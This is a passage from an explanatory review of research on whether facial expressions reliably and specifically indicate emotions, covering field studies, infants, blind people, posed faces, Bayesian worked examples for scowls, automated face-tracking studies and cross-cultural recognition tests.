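Their first analysis included only studies that used FACS to look for the complete expression. When one of the six emotions was present, the full predicted face appeared on average about one time in eight (a rate of .13). The second analysis also included partial expressions and other coding systems, and the rate rose to .23. By Barrett and colleagues' criteria, .13 is no support for reliability and .23 is weak support. Disgust had the highest rates and surprise the lowest.

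The third analysis used studies that measured how strong the emotion and the expression were, and found an average correlation of .30. If you picked two people at random and guessed that the one with the stronger expression had the stronger feeling, a correlation of .30 would make you right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlations of around .70 for amusement would make you right about 75% of the time. These percentages assume that both measures follow a bell curve.

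Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures. They pointed out that the association is up to 50% larger than a typical finding in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses in social and personality psychology. They also argued that Durán and Fernández-Dols had understated it by excluding within-person studies and studies of amusement from their main analyses of happiness.

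Witkower and colleagues are right that emotions and the predicted faces are connected, and the connection is strong for a field where most effects are small. Durán and Fernández-Dols are also right that the predicted face usually doesn't appear when the emotion does, although it should appear regularly if each emotion produces a facial signal. Their finding is the one that matters for judging what a particular person is feeling, because an average-sized effect in social psychology is far too weak to tell individuals apart.

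The complaint about exclusions is reasonable. Reisenzein and colleagues, who are critical of Ekman's theory, also rate within-person studies as the best evidence, and Ekman's category of happiness includes amusement. Adding those studies would raise the average for happiness, but it would mainly strengthen the case for that one emotion, because the within-person correlations for other emotions are mostly below .50.

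Defenders can also point to errors in measurement, which make a real relation look weaker than it is. The standard correction is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(consistency of measure 1 × consistency of measure 2)

If coders agree at about .80 and self-reports of emotion have a consistency of .70, an observed correlation of .30 implies a true one of about .40, and the guess about two people would be right 63% of the time. For the true correlation to be .70, the consistency of self-reports would have to be about .23, which would make them mostly noise. That would make it hard to explain the high correlations found in studies of amusement, which use the same methods.

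A face can be useful evidence of an emotion even if people seldom make it when they feel that emotion. Suppose that people are angry in 100 moments out of 1,000, and the full anger face appears in 13 of them. If the face also appears in 1% of the other 900 moments, anger accounts for 13 of the 22 faces (59%). If it appears in 5% of them, anger accounts for only 13 of 58 (22%). Either way, an observer relying on the face would miss 87 of the 100 angry moments. Most of the studies behind these averages did not report how often the face appears without the emotion, so they mainly show how much a face-reader would miss.

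### Judo winners and medallists

Winning an important match ought to produce strong happiness that nobody needs to hide. In two studies published in 2015, Carlos Crivelli, Fernández-Dols and a colleague looked for the Duchenne smile in judo fighters who had just won. This is the full happy face, with raised cheeks, which many psychologists regard as the sign of real happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners (15%) made it in the first study, and 25 of 119 (21%) in the second. All 8 in the first study were interacting with somebody when they smiled. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

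Fernández-Dols had found something similar with Olympic medallists in 1995. They smiled on the podium while facing the crowd, but not while waiting behind it or looking towards the flag. Presumably they were happy throughout, so this fits Fridlund's view that a smile is a signal to other people. A defender of Ekman could reply that athletes look solemn during an anthem because they are following a display rule, but that would not explain why they didn't smile while waiting behind the podium.

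Other field studies have given more support to the six-emotion theory. David Matsumoto and Bob Willingham reported in 2006 that Olympic judo fighters made the predicted faces at the end of medal matches. Barrett and colleagues cite the contrast between this study and the one by Crivelli's team as an example of field results that do not replicate well.

### Infants and children

Babies are a useful test because they cannot follow display rules. In a 2002 study, Bennett and two colleagues tried to provoke five emotions in one-year-olds and coded their faces. When an adult held the babies' arms to anger them, 24% made the movements of the anger face and 54% made those of the surprise face. When a masked stranger approached, 13% made the fear face and 37% the joy face. Some of the babies may have enjoyed the stranger, and this ground-truth problem limits what the study can show about fear. The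 problem matters less for the restrained babies, because few people would expect them to feel mainly surprised.

Anatomy can also produce a facial expression without any emotion. Babies often make the surprise face, with an open mouth and raised brows, when nothing surprising has happened, because opening the mouth lifts their eyebrows.

Older children often express anger with their voices. In a 2014 study, camera operators followed families at home for four days, and coders picked out the situations likely to involve anger, such as squabbles between siblings and parents refusing requests. Children raised their voices in 42% of these, whined in about 21% and scowled in 16.2%. The researchers suggested that children use whatever is most likely to get results, and that parents find it easier to ignore a scowl than a whine.

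A newer study measured how often babies see the proposed expressions. Katie Hoemann, Jeffrey Girard and colleagues analysed monthly hour-long home recordings of infants between 6 and 17 months old, according to *Babies rarely see exaggerated facial expressions used in emotion research*, a November 2026 article from the University of Kansas' KU News. The babies seldom saw full faces, and when they did, the faces rarely matched the proposed expressions exactly. The happy face was the most common, but it appeared for only 12% of the time that a full face was in view.

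The 12% is an estimate of how common the full happy face is in an ordinary home. It doesn't measure how often happy people smile, because it doesn't take into account what the people around the babies were feeling. If parents are happy for much more than 12% of the time they spend facing their babies, they must lack the full expression for most of the time they are happy. The finding also makes it less likely that babies learn about emotions mainly by seeing these faces.

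### People born blind

Matsumoto and Willingham reported in 2009 that blind judo athletes at the 2004 Paralympics and sighted athletes at the Olympics made very similar faces after winning and losing. This is often cited as evidence that expressions of emotion are inborn, because people who have been blind from birth cannot have copied their expressions from other faces.

A 2017 review by Dannyelle Valente and colleagues covered 21 studies, from 1932 to 2015, of facial expressions in blind people. The eight oldest reported that blind people make the predicted faces, but relied on the impressions of the researchers or their assistants. The other 13 used video and formal coding, and found that blind and sighted people moved their faces in similar ways during emotions. Barrett and colleagues conclude from these 13 studies that neither group made the six expressions with more than weak reliability.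 The studies were too few and too small for a meta-analysis.

Blind and sighted people make similar faces, which suggests that some spontaneous facial movements do not depend on watching others. This supports Ekman's view. Barrett and colleagues reply that blind people can learn about expressions from conversation, books and direct instruction. That could explain how a blind person knows that smiles go with happiness, but it is a less convincing explanation for the detailed facial movements people make in the seconds after a match. Even if those movements are inborn, they may accompany the emotion only some of the time, so these results don't show how often the two occur together.

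The facial expressions of blind and sighted people differ more when posed than when spontaneous. In studies where participants heard descriptions of emotional situations and made a suitable face, sighted people matched the standard expressions for negative emotions better than blind people did. People therefore seem to learn the standard poses partly by sight, but may not need sight to make spontaneous expressions.

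### Faces on request

Posed faces match the theory much better than spontaneous ones. In a 2007 study by Hillary Elfenbein and colleagues, students in Canada and Gabon practised in front of a mirror and then made faces that their friends would easily understand. Ten years later, Daniel Cordaro and colleagues had students in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States act out short scenarios, such as being insulted. Reviewing both studies, Barrett and colleagues found moderate to strong evidence of a common pose for anger, fear and surprise, with some variation between cultures. The evidence was weak to moderate for happiness, and weaker for disgust and sadness.

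Posed expressions show almost the opposite pattern to expressions during real emotions. People in different countries largely agree on how to pose surprise, yet in the 2021 meta-analyses surprise had the lowest rate of appearing with its predicted face. They also agree on how to pose fear, but in an earlier meta-analysis fear was the only emotion whose predicted face appeared no more often than chance. Disgust is hard to pose in a standard way, but has the highest rate when people feel it.

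One possible reason, supported by some evidence, is that separate brain circuits control voluntary and involuntary facial movements. People also probably pose what they believe an emotion looks like, and they are often wrong about their own behaviour. Elfenbein's participants were asked to make a face their friends would understand, so anyone following the instructions would choose the best-known expression for the emotion, whether or not they ever make that face when they feel it.

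By 2019, posing was also the only part of this question that researchers had tested systematically in remote, small-scale societies. Ekman read short emotional stories to Fore people in Papua New Guinea and asked them to show how their faces would look. He showed recordings of nine of them to 34 American students, who chose from six emotion words. The students picked the intended word 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger and 46% for disgust. For surprise (27%) and fear (18%), they did no better than guessing, which would give about 17%.

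Barrett and colleagues found no study that had measured how people in such societies move their faces when they feel an emotion. Ekman also photographed the Fore going about their daily lives in the 1960s, and concluded that they made the expected faces. But he had assigned an emotion to each picture himself, using what he knew of the situation. The Austrian ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt observed many more societies, but without a systematic coding method. His notes suggest that a quick raise of the eyebrows, which is part of both the surprise face and one version of the fear face, has no fixed meaning. It could be a greeting, a thank-you, the start of a flirtation or, in Samoa, a "yes".

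## How many different states one expression can accompany

People usually don't make the expected face when they feel an emotion. But an expression that rarely accompanies an emotion can still be good evidence of it. If only a few patients with a disease develop a certain rash, and nothing else causes it, a doctor who sees the rash can be nearly sure of the diagnosis. To judge whether a scowl means anger, an observer therefore needs to know how often people scowl when they are not angry. Most studies of facial expression do not answer this question of specificity.

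Specificity also depends on the setting. In 2020 a Canon subsidiary set up doors at its Beijing office to open when someone grinned, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026). Anyone who wanted to get in had a reason to grin, so a grin at those doors was poor evidence of happiness.

### A scowl worked through Bayes' rule

Suppose people scowl in 35% of angry episodes, a figure Barrett has often used. To keep the arithmetic easy, assume also that a person is angry 10% of the time and scowls 10% of the time when not angry.

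Out of 1,000 moments, the person is angry in 100 and scowls in 35 of those. In the other 900 moments the person scowls 90 times. That makes 125 scowls, of which 35 are angry, so a scowl means anger with a probability of 0.28. In the form of Bayes' rule:

P(anger | scowl) = (0.35 × 0.10) / (0.35 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.035 / 0.125 = 0.28

If people scowl only 2% of the time when they are not angry, the number of scowls without anger falls from 90 to 18, and the probability that a scowling person is angry rises to 35 out of 53, or 0.66. The table shows how this probability also changes with how common anger is.

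| How often anger is present | Non-angry scowling 10% of the time | Non-angry scowling 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 15% |
| 10% | 28% | 66% |
| 50% | 78% | 95% |

A scowl during a shouting match is much better evidence of anger than the same scowl in a library, where anger is rarer and people have other reasons to scowl.

Reducing scowls at times when people are not angry helps more than making angry people scowl every time. If angry people always scowled, but people still scowled 10% of the time when not angry, the probability that a scowling person is angry would be 100 out of 190, or 53%. If angry people scowled only 35% of the time, but the rate at other times fell to 2%, the probability would be 66%. With anger present 10% of the time and the 35% rate unchanged, the probability would reach 90% only if people scowled about 0.4% of the time when not angry, or in roughly four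 of 900 moments.

The absence of a scowl is even less informative. In the original example, the person is angry in 65 of the 875 moments without a scowl, so seeing no scowl lowers the probability of anger only from 10% to about 7%.

InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), a Ukrainian news item, reports the 35% figure for Western studies in an account of an article that Barrett and colleagues published in 2026. But Barrett was already using it by 2022, in a text that Jerz (2022) reproduces. There she credited it to meta-analyses, limited it to people in urban cultures and included faces that make only some of the movements of a scowl. When the 2019 review came out, she had put the rate at about 25%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*. With 25% in place of 35%, the two answers above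 become 22% and 58%, so the choice of rate matters less than the assumption about non-angry scowling.

### Why few studies measure it

A typical experiment provokes one emotion and counts how many people make the predicted face. To measure how specific that face is to the emotion, researchers would also have to film the same people in other states, including unemotional ones, and search all the footage for the same face. Coding that much video by hand is expensive.

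An experiment that compares only the six emotions might find that people scowl more in anger than in fear or sadness, but it would miss scowls that have other causes. Northeastern Global News' *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* gives the example of a person who scowls at a menu because they forgot their reading glasses. Anyone who uses the scowl to detect anger also needs to know how often people scowl when they are concentrating, squinting or in pain.

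Barrett estimates that roughly half of Westerners' scowls do not come from anger, in an argument that Bownds (2024) reproduces. She and her colleagues found the same share in a study of actors' photographs, described below. No one can apply the share from the photographs to daily life without knowing how often people there are angry.

### Faces of thought and company

When people explain their own expressions, they often name states outside the six-emotion model. In a 2003 study by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Adam Cohen, American college students watched for facial expressions, noted the movements and reported what the person said they were expressing. Confusion was the most common answer for lopsided expressions, and it was common for symmetrical ones too. Concentration and worry also came up often. The students noted only the faces that caught their attention, so the study does not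 show what share of all lowered brows come from thinking. The results suggest that a label set without confusion or concentration, during which learners often lower their brows, will put many everyday faces in the wrong category.

Smiles vary at least as much with company as with success. In 1979 Robert Kraut and Robert Johnston published observations of bowlers after 1,793 balls. The bowlers often smiled when looking at or talking to other people, but not necessarily after a strike or a spare. In a second set of 166 balls, bowlers rarely smiled while facing the pins and often smiled when facing their friends. The researchers also observed 663 pedestrians, who were much more likely to smile if they were talking, but only slightly more likely to in good weather than in bad.

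These results fit Fridlund's view that a smile is a message to someone, but they do not show that happiness is irrelevant. At an ice hockey game, where Kraut and Johnston recorded 3,726 faces, fans smiled when they were socially involved and also when something went well for their team. The researchers also did not ask the bowlers how they felt. They used a strike as a stand-in for happiness, which may be a weak one for someone who is losing badly.

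People even smile when they are frustrated. In 2012 Ehsan Hoque, Daniel McDuff and Rosalind Picard, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared acted with real frustration. When they asked people to act frustrated, 90% of the performances contained no smile. When they frustrated people with an online form that kept going wrong, 90% smiled, although they reported being significantly frustrated. Some studies have found that amused people smile at a similar rate. If so, a smile doesn't help an observer tell whether a person is frustrated or amused.

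The timing of the smile was more useful. People who watched the recordings did worse than chance at recognising the frustrated smiles, but a program that tracked how each smile developed separated them from delighted ones with 92% accuracy. So a still photograph can lose information that a video keeps. The program only had to choose between two situations that the researchers had set up, so the 92% does not cover polite, nervous or embarrassed smiles.

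### The Duchenne smile

Ekman agreed that people smile for many reasons but argued that one kind of smile is different. In the nineteenth century, the French neurologist Guillaume Duchenne used electric current to contract facial muscles one at a time. He concluded that anyone can pull up the lip corners at will, but only real joy moves the muscle around the eye, which raises the cheeks (AU6). Ekman named the smile with raised cheeks the Duchenne smile.

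In 1990 Ekman, Richard Davidson and Wallace Friesen recorded people's facial expressions and the electrical activity in their brains as they watched pleasant and unpleasant films. Duchenne smiles were associated with reports of enjoyment and with a different pattern of brain activity from other smiles.

If the theory is right, people who smile on request should rarely produce a Duchenne smile. Eva Krumhuber and Antony Manstead tested this in 2009 by comparing people who smiled at something funny with people they had told to smile. The two groups made Duchenne smiles about equally often. Observers who later watched the recordings could partly tell spontaneous from deliberate smiles, but they relied less on the eyes than on how symmetrical the smile was, how long it lasted at its peak and whether the face also made movements that did not fit enjoyment.

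In a larger test in 2021, Jeffrey Girard, Jeffrey Cohn and two colleagues analysed 751 smiles from 136 people who had done tasks meant to cause amusement, embarrassment, fear or physical pain and reported how they felt. Narrowed eyes during a smile gave some information about positive emotion, but were not specific to it. Other features of the smile mostly provided the same information, and its value depended heavily on the task.

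Anatomy may explain part of this. A broad smile pushes up the cheeks, so it can wrinkle the skin beside the eyes without much help from the eye muscle. AU6 would then partly reflect how strong a smile is. Strong smiles go with amusement more than weak ones do, which would account for Ekman's results, but a person can also smile broadly for a camera.

On this evidence, the raised cheeks of a Duchenne smile are a modest clue to enjoyment, and an observer who knows nothing else would do better to use them than to ignore them. They do not justify the popular rule that a smile with wrinkled eyes is real and one without them is fake. Most of the winning judo fighters in the previous section smiled without raising their cheeks or did not smile at all.

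### Professional actors and the anger face

Few studies have measured reliability and specificity in the same set of faces. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, including Barrett, 2021) measured both, using photographs from two books by Howard Schatz, who gave professional actors short scenes to play. In one scene, a biker comes out of a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his motorcycle. Most studies of posed faces instead give untrained people a sentence such as "You have been insulted, and you are very angry about it", which strongly suggests the standard expression.

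The team used 604 photographs of 155 actors. To decide which emotion each scene involved, they asked 839 Americans to read the scenes without the pictures and rate each one for 13 emotions. They assigned a scene to the emotion with the highest typical rating, which gave 128 anger scenes, 94 fear scenes and 64 happiness scenes. Three trained coders then recorded the actors' facial movements with FACS. The researchers rejected automatic coding because their coders found that the programs consistently got some action units wrong.

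They scored how closely each face matched the predicted one with this formula:

match = 2 × (number of shared action units) / (total number of action units in both faces)

A score of 1 means the two faces are identical, and 0 means they have nothing in common. The team counted a score of .40 or more as a match, which is generous. The EMFACS anger face has four action units, so an actor who only lowered the brows would score 2 × 1 / (1 + 4) = .40 against it, just enough for a match. The researchers worked with several versions of each predicted face, so the threshold was not always this easy to meet.

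Even so, actors scowled in only about 30% of the anger scenes. Typical match scores were below .40 for most emotions. They were higher for happiness (.50), fear (.44), surprise (.44) and awe, though only two scenes involved awe.

Half of the scowls came from scenes about something other than anger. That was the lowest such share among the nine emotions for which the team could calculate it. On average, 58% of the faces that matched an emotion's predicted expression came from scenes about a different emotion.

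Le Mau and colleagues call this share the "false positive rate", but in medicine that term usually means the proportion of healthy people who test positive. The equivalent here is the proportion of non-anger scenes in which the actor scowled, which was much lower. If actors scowled in 30% of the 128 anger scenes, they made about 38 angry scowls. If those were half of all scowls, about 38 more came from the other 476 scenes, a rate of about 8%.

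The 8% is the more useful number because it can be used in Bayes' rule to estimate how often a scowl accompanies anger in other settings. Anger scenes made up 21% of the books, and about half the scowls there accompanied anger. If people were angry 10% of the time and scowled at the same rates as the actors, 29% of their scowls would accompany anger. If they were angry 2% of the time, 7% would.

The researchers repeated the analysis on the 444 most intense scenes to check whether many scenes had been too mild to bring out the full expression, as Ekman's defenders could argue. The actors matched the predicted faces no more often than before, and the average share of matching faces that accompanied a different emotion rose from 58% to 77%. One likely reason is that the intense scenes involved more emotions at once, so a single label fitted them less well.

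The team also used a program to group the scenes by their emotion ratings, without predefined groups, and looked for groups in which the actors' faces were alike. Of the 34 groups with at least moderate similarity, only one resembled a predicted face for a single emotion, fear. In another, the actors raised their cheeks, tightened their eyelids and smiled in scenes that raters had linked to happiness, interest, pride and surprise. This part of the study is weaker evidence against the standard categories because ten of the 12 most consistent groups contained only two to four pictures, and small groups can look consistent by chance.

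A more basic objection is that actors are not feeling what they portray. A good actor may avoid the obvious expression, and a photographer may prefer an unusual picture for a book. Either habit would lower the rate of standard faces. But actors also have to make themselves understood, which should push them towards expressions that audiences know. The study suggests that even people whose job is to convey emotion do not rely on a fixed face for each one. It does not measure how often people scowl in real anger, though its 30% is close to the figures from studies of real emotion.

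### Groups and individuals

A weak sign can still be useful for describing a group. Suppose 1,000 people watch a video and 150 of them scowl. If angry people scowl 35% of the time and others 10% of the time, the share of angry viewers, p, follows from the overall rate:

0.15 = 0.35p + 0.10(1 − p), so p = 0.20

About 200 viewers were angry, but only 70 of the 150 who scowled were among them. Anyone who assumed a scowling viewer was angry would be wrong more often than right.

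The group estimate also depends on the background rate staying the same. If the video contained small print that made 15% of calm viewers scowl, the same 150 scowls would appear with nobody angry. Averaging over more people reduces random error but not this kind of error, because the extra viewers read the same small print.

Studies that link faces to mental states usually report group-level associations, and some are fragile even at that level. *Artificial intelligence analysis of facial movements and satisfaction in online medical lectures* compared facial movements with viewers' satisfaction. Among 39 people who watched live, more satisfied viewers spent longer blinking, but satisfaction had no significant link with any of the six other movements, including smiling and lowering the brows. Among the 39 who did not watch live, no movement was linked to satisfaction. When researchers test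 many movements in two small groups, one link can easily appear by chance, and a lecturer would be unwise to judge a student by it.

A study of married couples shows that a difference between groups can fall far short of a test for one couple. *Characterizing multidimensional facial synchrony for relationship quality detection* (Fora, Miville and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of couples discussing personal topics. Affectiva's software tracked 20 facial movements in each partner, 25 times a second. To measure how much a couple's faces moved together, the researchers multiplied the two partners' values for each movement at each instant and added up the results over short stretches of time. A program then sorted the couples into two clusters without using data on how happy they were. One cluster consisted mainly of couples who had reported lower satisfaction.

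The researchers report that their method separated the clusters more cleanly than a simpler analysis, with a silhouette score of .80 against .46. That score measures how compact and distinct the clusters are, and even perfectly distinct clusters can mix happy with unhappy couples. According to Prada (2026), in *Researchers Use AI Facial Tracking To Spot Unhappy Marriages*, the software at one point grouped half of the happy couples with the unhappy ones.

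The labels also describe milder differences than the headline suggests. Each partner could score up to 45 on a questionnaire about the marriage, and the researchers classed a couple as "Distressed/At-Risk" if their combined score was below 80 out of 90. A usual clinical cut-off for distress is 29 or below for one person, so two partners who each scored 39 would get this label despite being 10 points above that cut-off. The researchers chose 80 partly by looking at how the couples clustered, which makes the match between clusters and satisfaction look better than it would with a cut-off fixed beforehand. Only 27 of about 150 couples had enough usable video, and the analysis used one minute from each.

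Even on favourable assumptions, this would not work as a test. Suppose the software flagged every dissatisfied couple but also half of the satisfied ones. In the study, 14 of the 27 couples were in the less satisfied group, so about two thirds of the flagged couples would belong there. But if a counsellor used it on 1,000 couples of whom 100 were dissatisfied, it would flag all 100 along with 450 satisfied couples, so only 18% of the flagged couples would be dissatisfied. Fora and colleagues call the work a proof of concept that is not ready for clinical use.

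## What observers see in other people's faces

Much of the influence of the six-emotion theory comes from studies of observers rather than of people having emotions. Researchers showed photographs of faces to people in many countries, and most chose the same emotion word for the same face. The people in nearly all the photographs were posing, so nobody could check whether an observer who answered "angry" was right. Barrett and colleagues therefore say that these studies measure what people infer from a face, although researchers usually call it emotion recognition.

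Agreement among observers would still matter if it held everywhere. If people with no contact with each other all read a scowl as anger, an inborn link between scowling and anger would be a natural explanation.

### The classic studies

In the standard experiment, called a forced-choice task, a participant looks at a photograph of a posed face and picks one word from a short list of emotions. *Facial Expressions* (Ekman, 1999) gathers results from 21 literate countries, ten of them outside the West. The lists had six to ten words. In every country, a majority chose the intended word for happiness, sadness and disgust. The same was true of surprise in 20 countries, fear in 19 and anger in 18. In the six cases without a majority, the intended word was still the most common answer.

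Ekman's team kept only photographs in which the actor had made the facial movements that the theory specified. Izard showed a large set of photographs to American students and kept those they agreed on, which partly explains the high agreement among Americans in his results. Both methods favour clear poses, and observers may agree less about the faces people make in daily life.

In 2002 Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady published a meta-analysis of 87 such studies, with over 22,000 participants from more than 20 cultures. All but four studies used posed expressions, and all but four used forced choice. By Barrett and colleagues' criteria, agreement was strong when people judged faces from their own culture and moderate when they judged faces from other cultures.

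Psychologists call this difference the own-group advantage. One explanation is that expressions have something like dialects. *Vocal communication across cultures*, an article on voice research, describes how people who interact with each other develop small shared habits of expression that outsiders find harder to read. The theory allows for a common core, since a frown is unlikely to become a smile anywhere. But observers from one country may still misread faces from another, even when both groups use roughly the same expressions.

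### Ekman and the Fore

People in all 21 countries could have learned the standard expressions from films and magazines, so Ekman looked among the Fore of Papua New Guinea for observers who had seen neither.

An early test, published in 1969, still had participants choose from a list of words. Its Fore participants had more contact with the West than those Ekman studied later. Penn State's online textbook chapter *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* reproduces the results. The table shows the percentage who chose the intended word, or the most common word if that was different. Guessing among six words would give about 17%.

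| Face shown | United States | Japan | Fore, tested in Pidgin | Fore, tested in Fore | Sadong of Borneo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 97 | 87 | 99 | 82 | 92 |
| Fear | 88 | 71 | 46 | 54 | 40 |
| Disgust | 82 | 82 | 29 | 44 | "Sadness" 26 |
| Anger | 69 | 63 | 56 | 50 | 64 |
| Surprise | 91 | 87 | 38 | "Fear" 45 | 36 |
| Sadness | 73 | 74 | 55 | "Anger" 56 | 52 |

Only the smile got similar answers everywhere. Ekman wrote that majorities in different literate countries never disagreed about which emotion a face showed. But most of the Fore who took the test in their own language called the sad face angry. The samples were small, with 32 Fore and 15 Sadong adults in all.

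For his main study, Ekman replaced lists of words with short stories, because the Fore had no written language and remembering a list read aloud is tedious. He first asked people to make up stories to explain the faces in his photographs, and used the common themes to write one or two stories for each emotion. His translator read out a story, such as "His child has died, and he feels very sad", and the listener pointed to one of three photographs. In the fear story, a man sits alone in his house without a weapon while a wild pig stands in the doorway.

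In 1971, Ekman and Friesen published a study of 189 adults and 130 children. Adults picked the intended face from three photographs 86% to 100% of the time for happiness, 82% to 87% for anger and 69% to 87% for sadness, depending on which other two photographs they saw. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

The fear results varied most. An average of 75% of adults chose the fear face when neither alternative showed surprise. The average fell to 41% when one did, and 28% chose the fear face when the alternatives were surprise and sadness. Ekman concluded that the Fore did not distinguish fear from surprise. But the confusion was largely in one direction, since 71% chose the surprise face for the surprise story when the alternatives were fear and disgust.

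Penn State takes the children's high scores, which were often above the adults', as support for an inborn ability. But the children chose between two photographs, so they would have been right about half the time by guessing, and nobody tested whether they would choose the fear face over the surprise face for the pig story.

Fear was also the hardest emotion to identify when American students judged the faces that Fore people had posed. The students chose the intended word 73% of the time for happiness but only 18% for fear. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a review published in February 2026, summarises the results more favourably, describing the students as recognising the poses "with high accuracy".

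Critics have suggested that Ekman's team gave the Fore unintended hints. Ekman's best reply is a study of the Dani, an even more isolated people in what is now Indonesian New Guinea. The anthropologist Karl Heider and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch thought Ekman was wrong and learned his method to disprove him, but they got nearly the same results. Their expectations can hardly have pushed the Dani towards Ekman's answers. But because they used his method, the study does not rule out a flaw in the method itself.

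### How a short list raises agreement

Forced-choice tests can produce high agreement about an expression that many observers do not recognise. A participant who has no idea what a wrinkled nose means must still choose among anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

1. She knows what a happy face looks like, and this is not one. Five words are left.
2. She also knows the standard faces for surprise, sadness and anger, and rules out those words. Two are left, disgust and fear.
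3. She guesses, and has a 50% chance of choosing "disgust".
4. If she has already used "fear" for an earlier photograph, only "disgust" is left, and she is certain to get it right.

The researcher records her answer as recognition of disgust in either case. If a share r of the participants really recognise the face and the rest guess among m remaining words, then

agreement = r + (1 − r) / m

| Words left to guess from | Agreement if nobody recognises the face | Agreement if 40% recognise it |
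|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 60% |
| 2 | 50% | 70% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

We would expect a score of 70% if only 40% of participants recognised the face and the others narrowed the list to two words and guessed, so the score is weaker evidence than it looks. Comparing it with a chance level of 17% does not correct for this, because 17% is the chance of guessing correctly from all six words.

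The list also limits what observers can say. If it omits "puzzled", someone who thinks a scowling person is puzzled has to choose another word, and "angry" is probably the closest. In a 1996 study, James Carroll and James Russell gave participants stories that fitted other states, and the participants described scowling faces as determined or puzzled and gasping faces as pained.

### Russell's critique and the replies

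Russell criticized the classic studies in a long 1994 article and has extended his criticism since. *Moving on from the Basic Emotion Theory of Facial Expressions* (Russell, 2015) lists several features of these studies that raise agreement. The expressions are exaggerated poses, each participant sees the whole set and can compare them, nothing shows the person's situation, and participants choose their answers from a list. He does not think any one of these invalidates the results, but he argues that their effects add up. Agreement falls sharply, for instance, when observers judge spontaneous faces instead of posed ones.

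Ekman's first reply was that a list of emotion words cannot produce agreement by itself. If "fear" and "anger" were as unrelated to the faces as nonsense syllables such as "oto" or "nim", he argued, people would have chosen at random and disagreed.

Russell and his colleagues later tried a nonsense word. Participants matched several standard faces with the standard emotion words, then saw a new expression with a list that included "pax". Both children and adults tended to choose "pax" for the new face. No emotion is called pax, so they must have chosen it because they had already used the other words or could rule them out. These experiments show that people can agree on a meaningless label, but not that all the agreement in the classic studies came from elimination, because people can only eliminate words if they have some idea where those words belong. Russell thinks elimination accounts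 for the high scores of some emotion words but not all.

Ekman also pointed to free-labelling studies, in which people chose their own words. Izard had run them in Britain, France, Greece and the United States, and Jerry Boucher and Gary Carlson in the United States and Malaysia, including with the Temuan, an aboriginal group. The words people chose were mostly close to the ones on the researchers' lists. Russell had even run one himself, with Canadians, Greeks and Japanese. In 17 of 18 combinations of group and emotion, the most common answer was the one Ekman expected. The exception was the fear face, which Japanese participants most often called surprised.

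This is good evidence that the standard faces suggest the standard emotions to many people in literate societies. It is weaker evidence that people agree strongly, because the most common answer can come from well under half the participants. Researchers also have to decide which of the participants' words count as the same emotion, and Ekman acknowledged that neither Izard nor Boucher and Carlson had said much about how they did this.

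Barrett and colleagues reviewed studies in which city-dwellers labelled faces in their own words. They found moderate agreement about posed faces and weak agreement about spontaneous ones. Specificity was usually weak in the studies that measured it. For example, people also called faces other than the scowl "angry".

Izard (1994) instead replied, in *Innate and Universal Facial Expressions*, that Russell had attacked only the idea that people everywhere give faces the same verbal meaning, and that much of the evidence for inborn expressions does not depend on language. This is a fair defence of the wider theory, but in making it Izard concedes some ground on the observer studies, the best-known evidence for that theory. The evidence on how people move their faces has the problems described in earlier sections.

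### The Himba, the Hadza and the Trobriand Islanders

Researchers published no tests of this kind in small-scale societies between 1976 and 2008. Several teams have since run new ones, often with tasks that give participants less help. Gendron et al. (2018) review the results and conclude that support for universal recognition is much weaker in these tasks. The three reviewers include Barrett and ran many of the studies themselves, so they are no more neutral than Ekman.

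Maria Gendron's team asked Himba people in Namibia to sort photographs of posed faces into piles by feeling, without giving them emotion words. The participants rarely mixed pleasant faces with unpleasant ones, but their piles did not follow the six categories. They often described the faces as actions, such as "smiling" or "looking", while Americans mostly named emotions. Because the Himba could tell pleasant from unpleasant without being given emotion words, Popular Science's *Facial Expressions Aren’t As Universal As Scientists Have Thought* goes too far in concluding that reading an emotion correctly "hinges entirely on how those emotions are presented".

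The Hadza of Tanzania gather much of their food from the wild, in surroundings that may resemble those of our ancestors, so they are a good group for testing whether recognising expressions evolved to help hunter-gatherers survive. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies. In one, 48 adults listened to a story and chose a face, as the Fore had done. They did better than chance when one face was pleasant and the other unpleasant, which does not require recognising a particular emotion. Participants who had been to school or spoke Swahili matched the expected faces more consistently. Among the 27 with the least outside contact, only 12 reliably chose the gasping face for the fear story.

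In the other study, 43 Hadza adults described faces in their own words. The expected label was given by 44% of participants for smiles and 65% for scowls, both above chance. But participants also often used "anger" for frowning, nose-wrinkling and gasping faces, so their answers are weak evidence that the scowl in particular expresses anger.

In *Recognizing spontaneous facial expressions of emotion in a small-scale society*, Crivelli et al. (2017) tested Trobriand Islanders, who live off the coast of Papua New Guinea. They used five pictures that Ekman had taken of the Fore in daily life and published as examples of happiness, sadness, anger, surprise and disgust. When 32 Trobrianders aged 14 to 17 described the faces freely, they did not use Ekman's labels more often than chance, though they often agreed with each other on other words. In a rating task, Trobrianders largely agreed with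 Americans about how pleasant and how activated the people looked. Ekman had inferred the emotions himself, so either he or the teenagers may have misread the faces.

Another set of Trobriand results is harder for Ekman's theory to explain. Adolescents who were shown the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners associate with fear consistently said that the person intended to attack. Crivelli's team has also found the gasping face used as a threat in carvings and masks from several cultures, including the Maori. The adolescents agreed on a meaning nearly the opposite of Ekman's, whereas difficulty with the task alone should have produced scattered answers. Ekman had written that evidence against universality would be a face that most people in one culture read as, say, anger and most in another read as fear. The Trobriand result comes close to that, though it rests on two samples, of 36 and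 58 adolescents, from one society.

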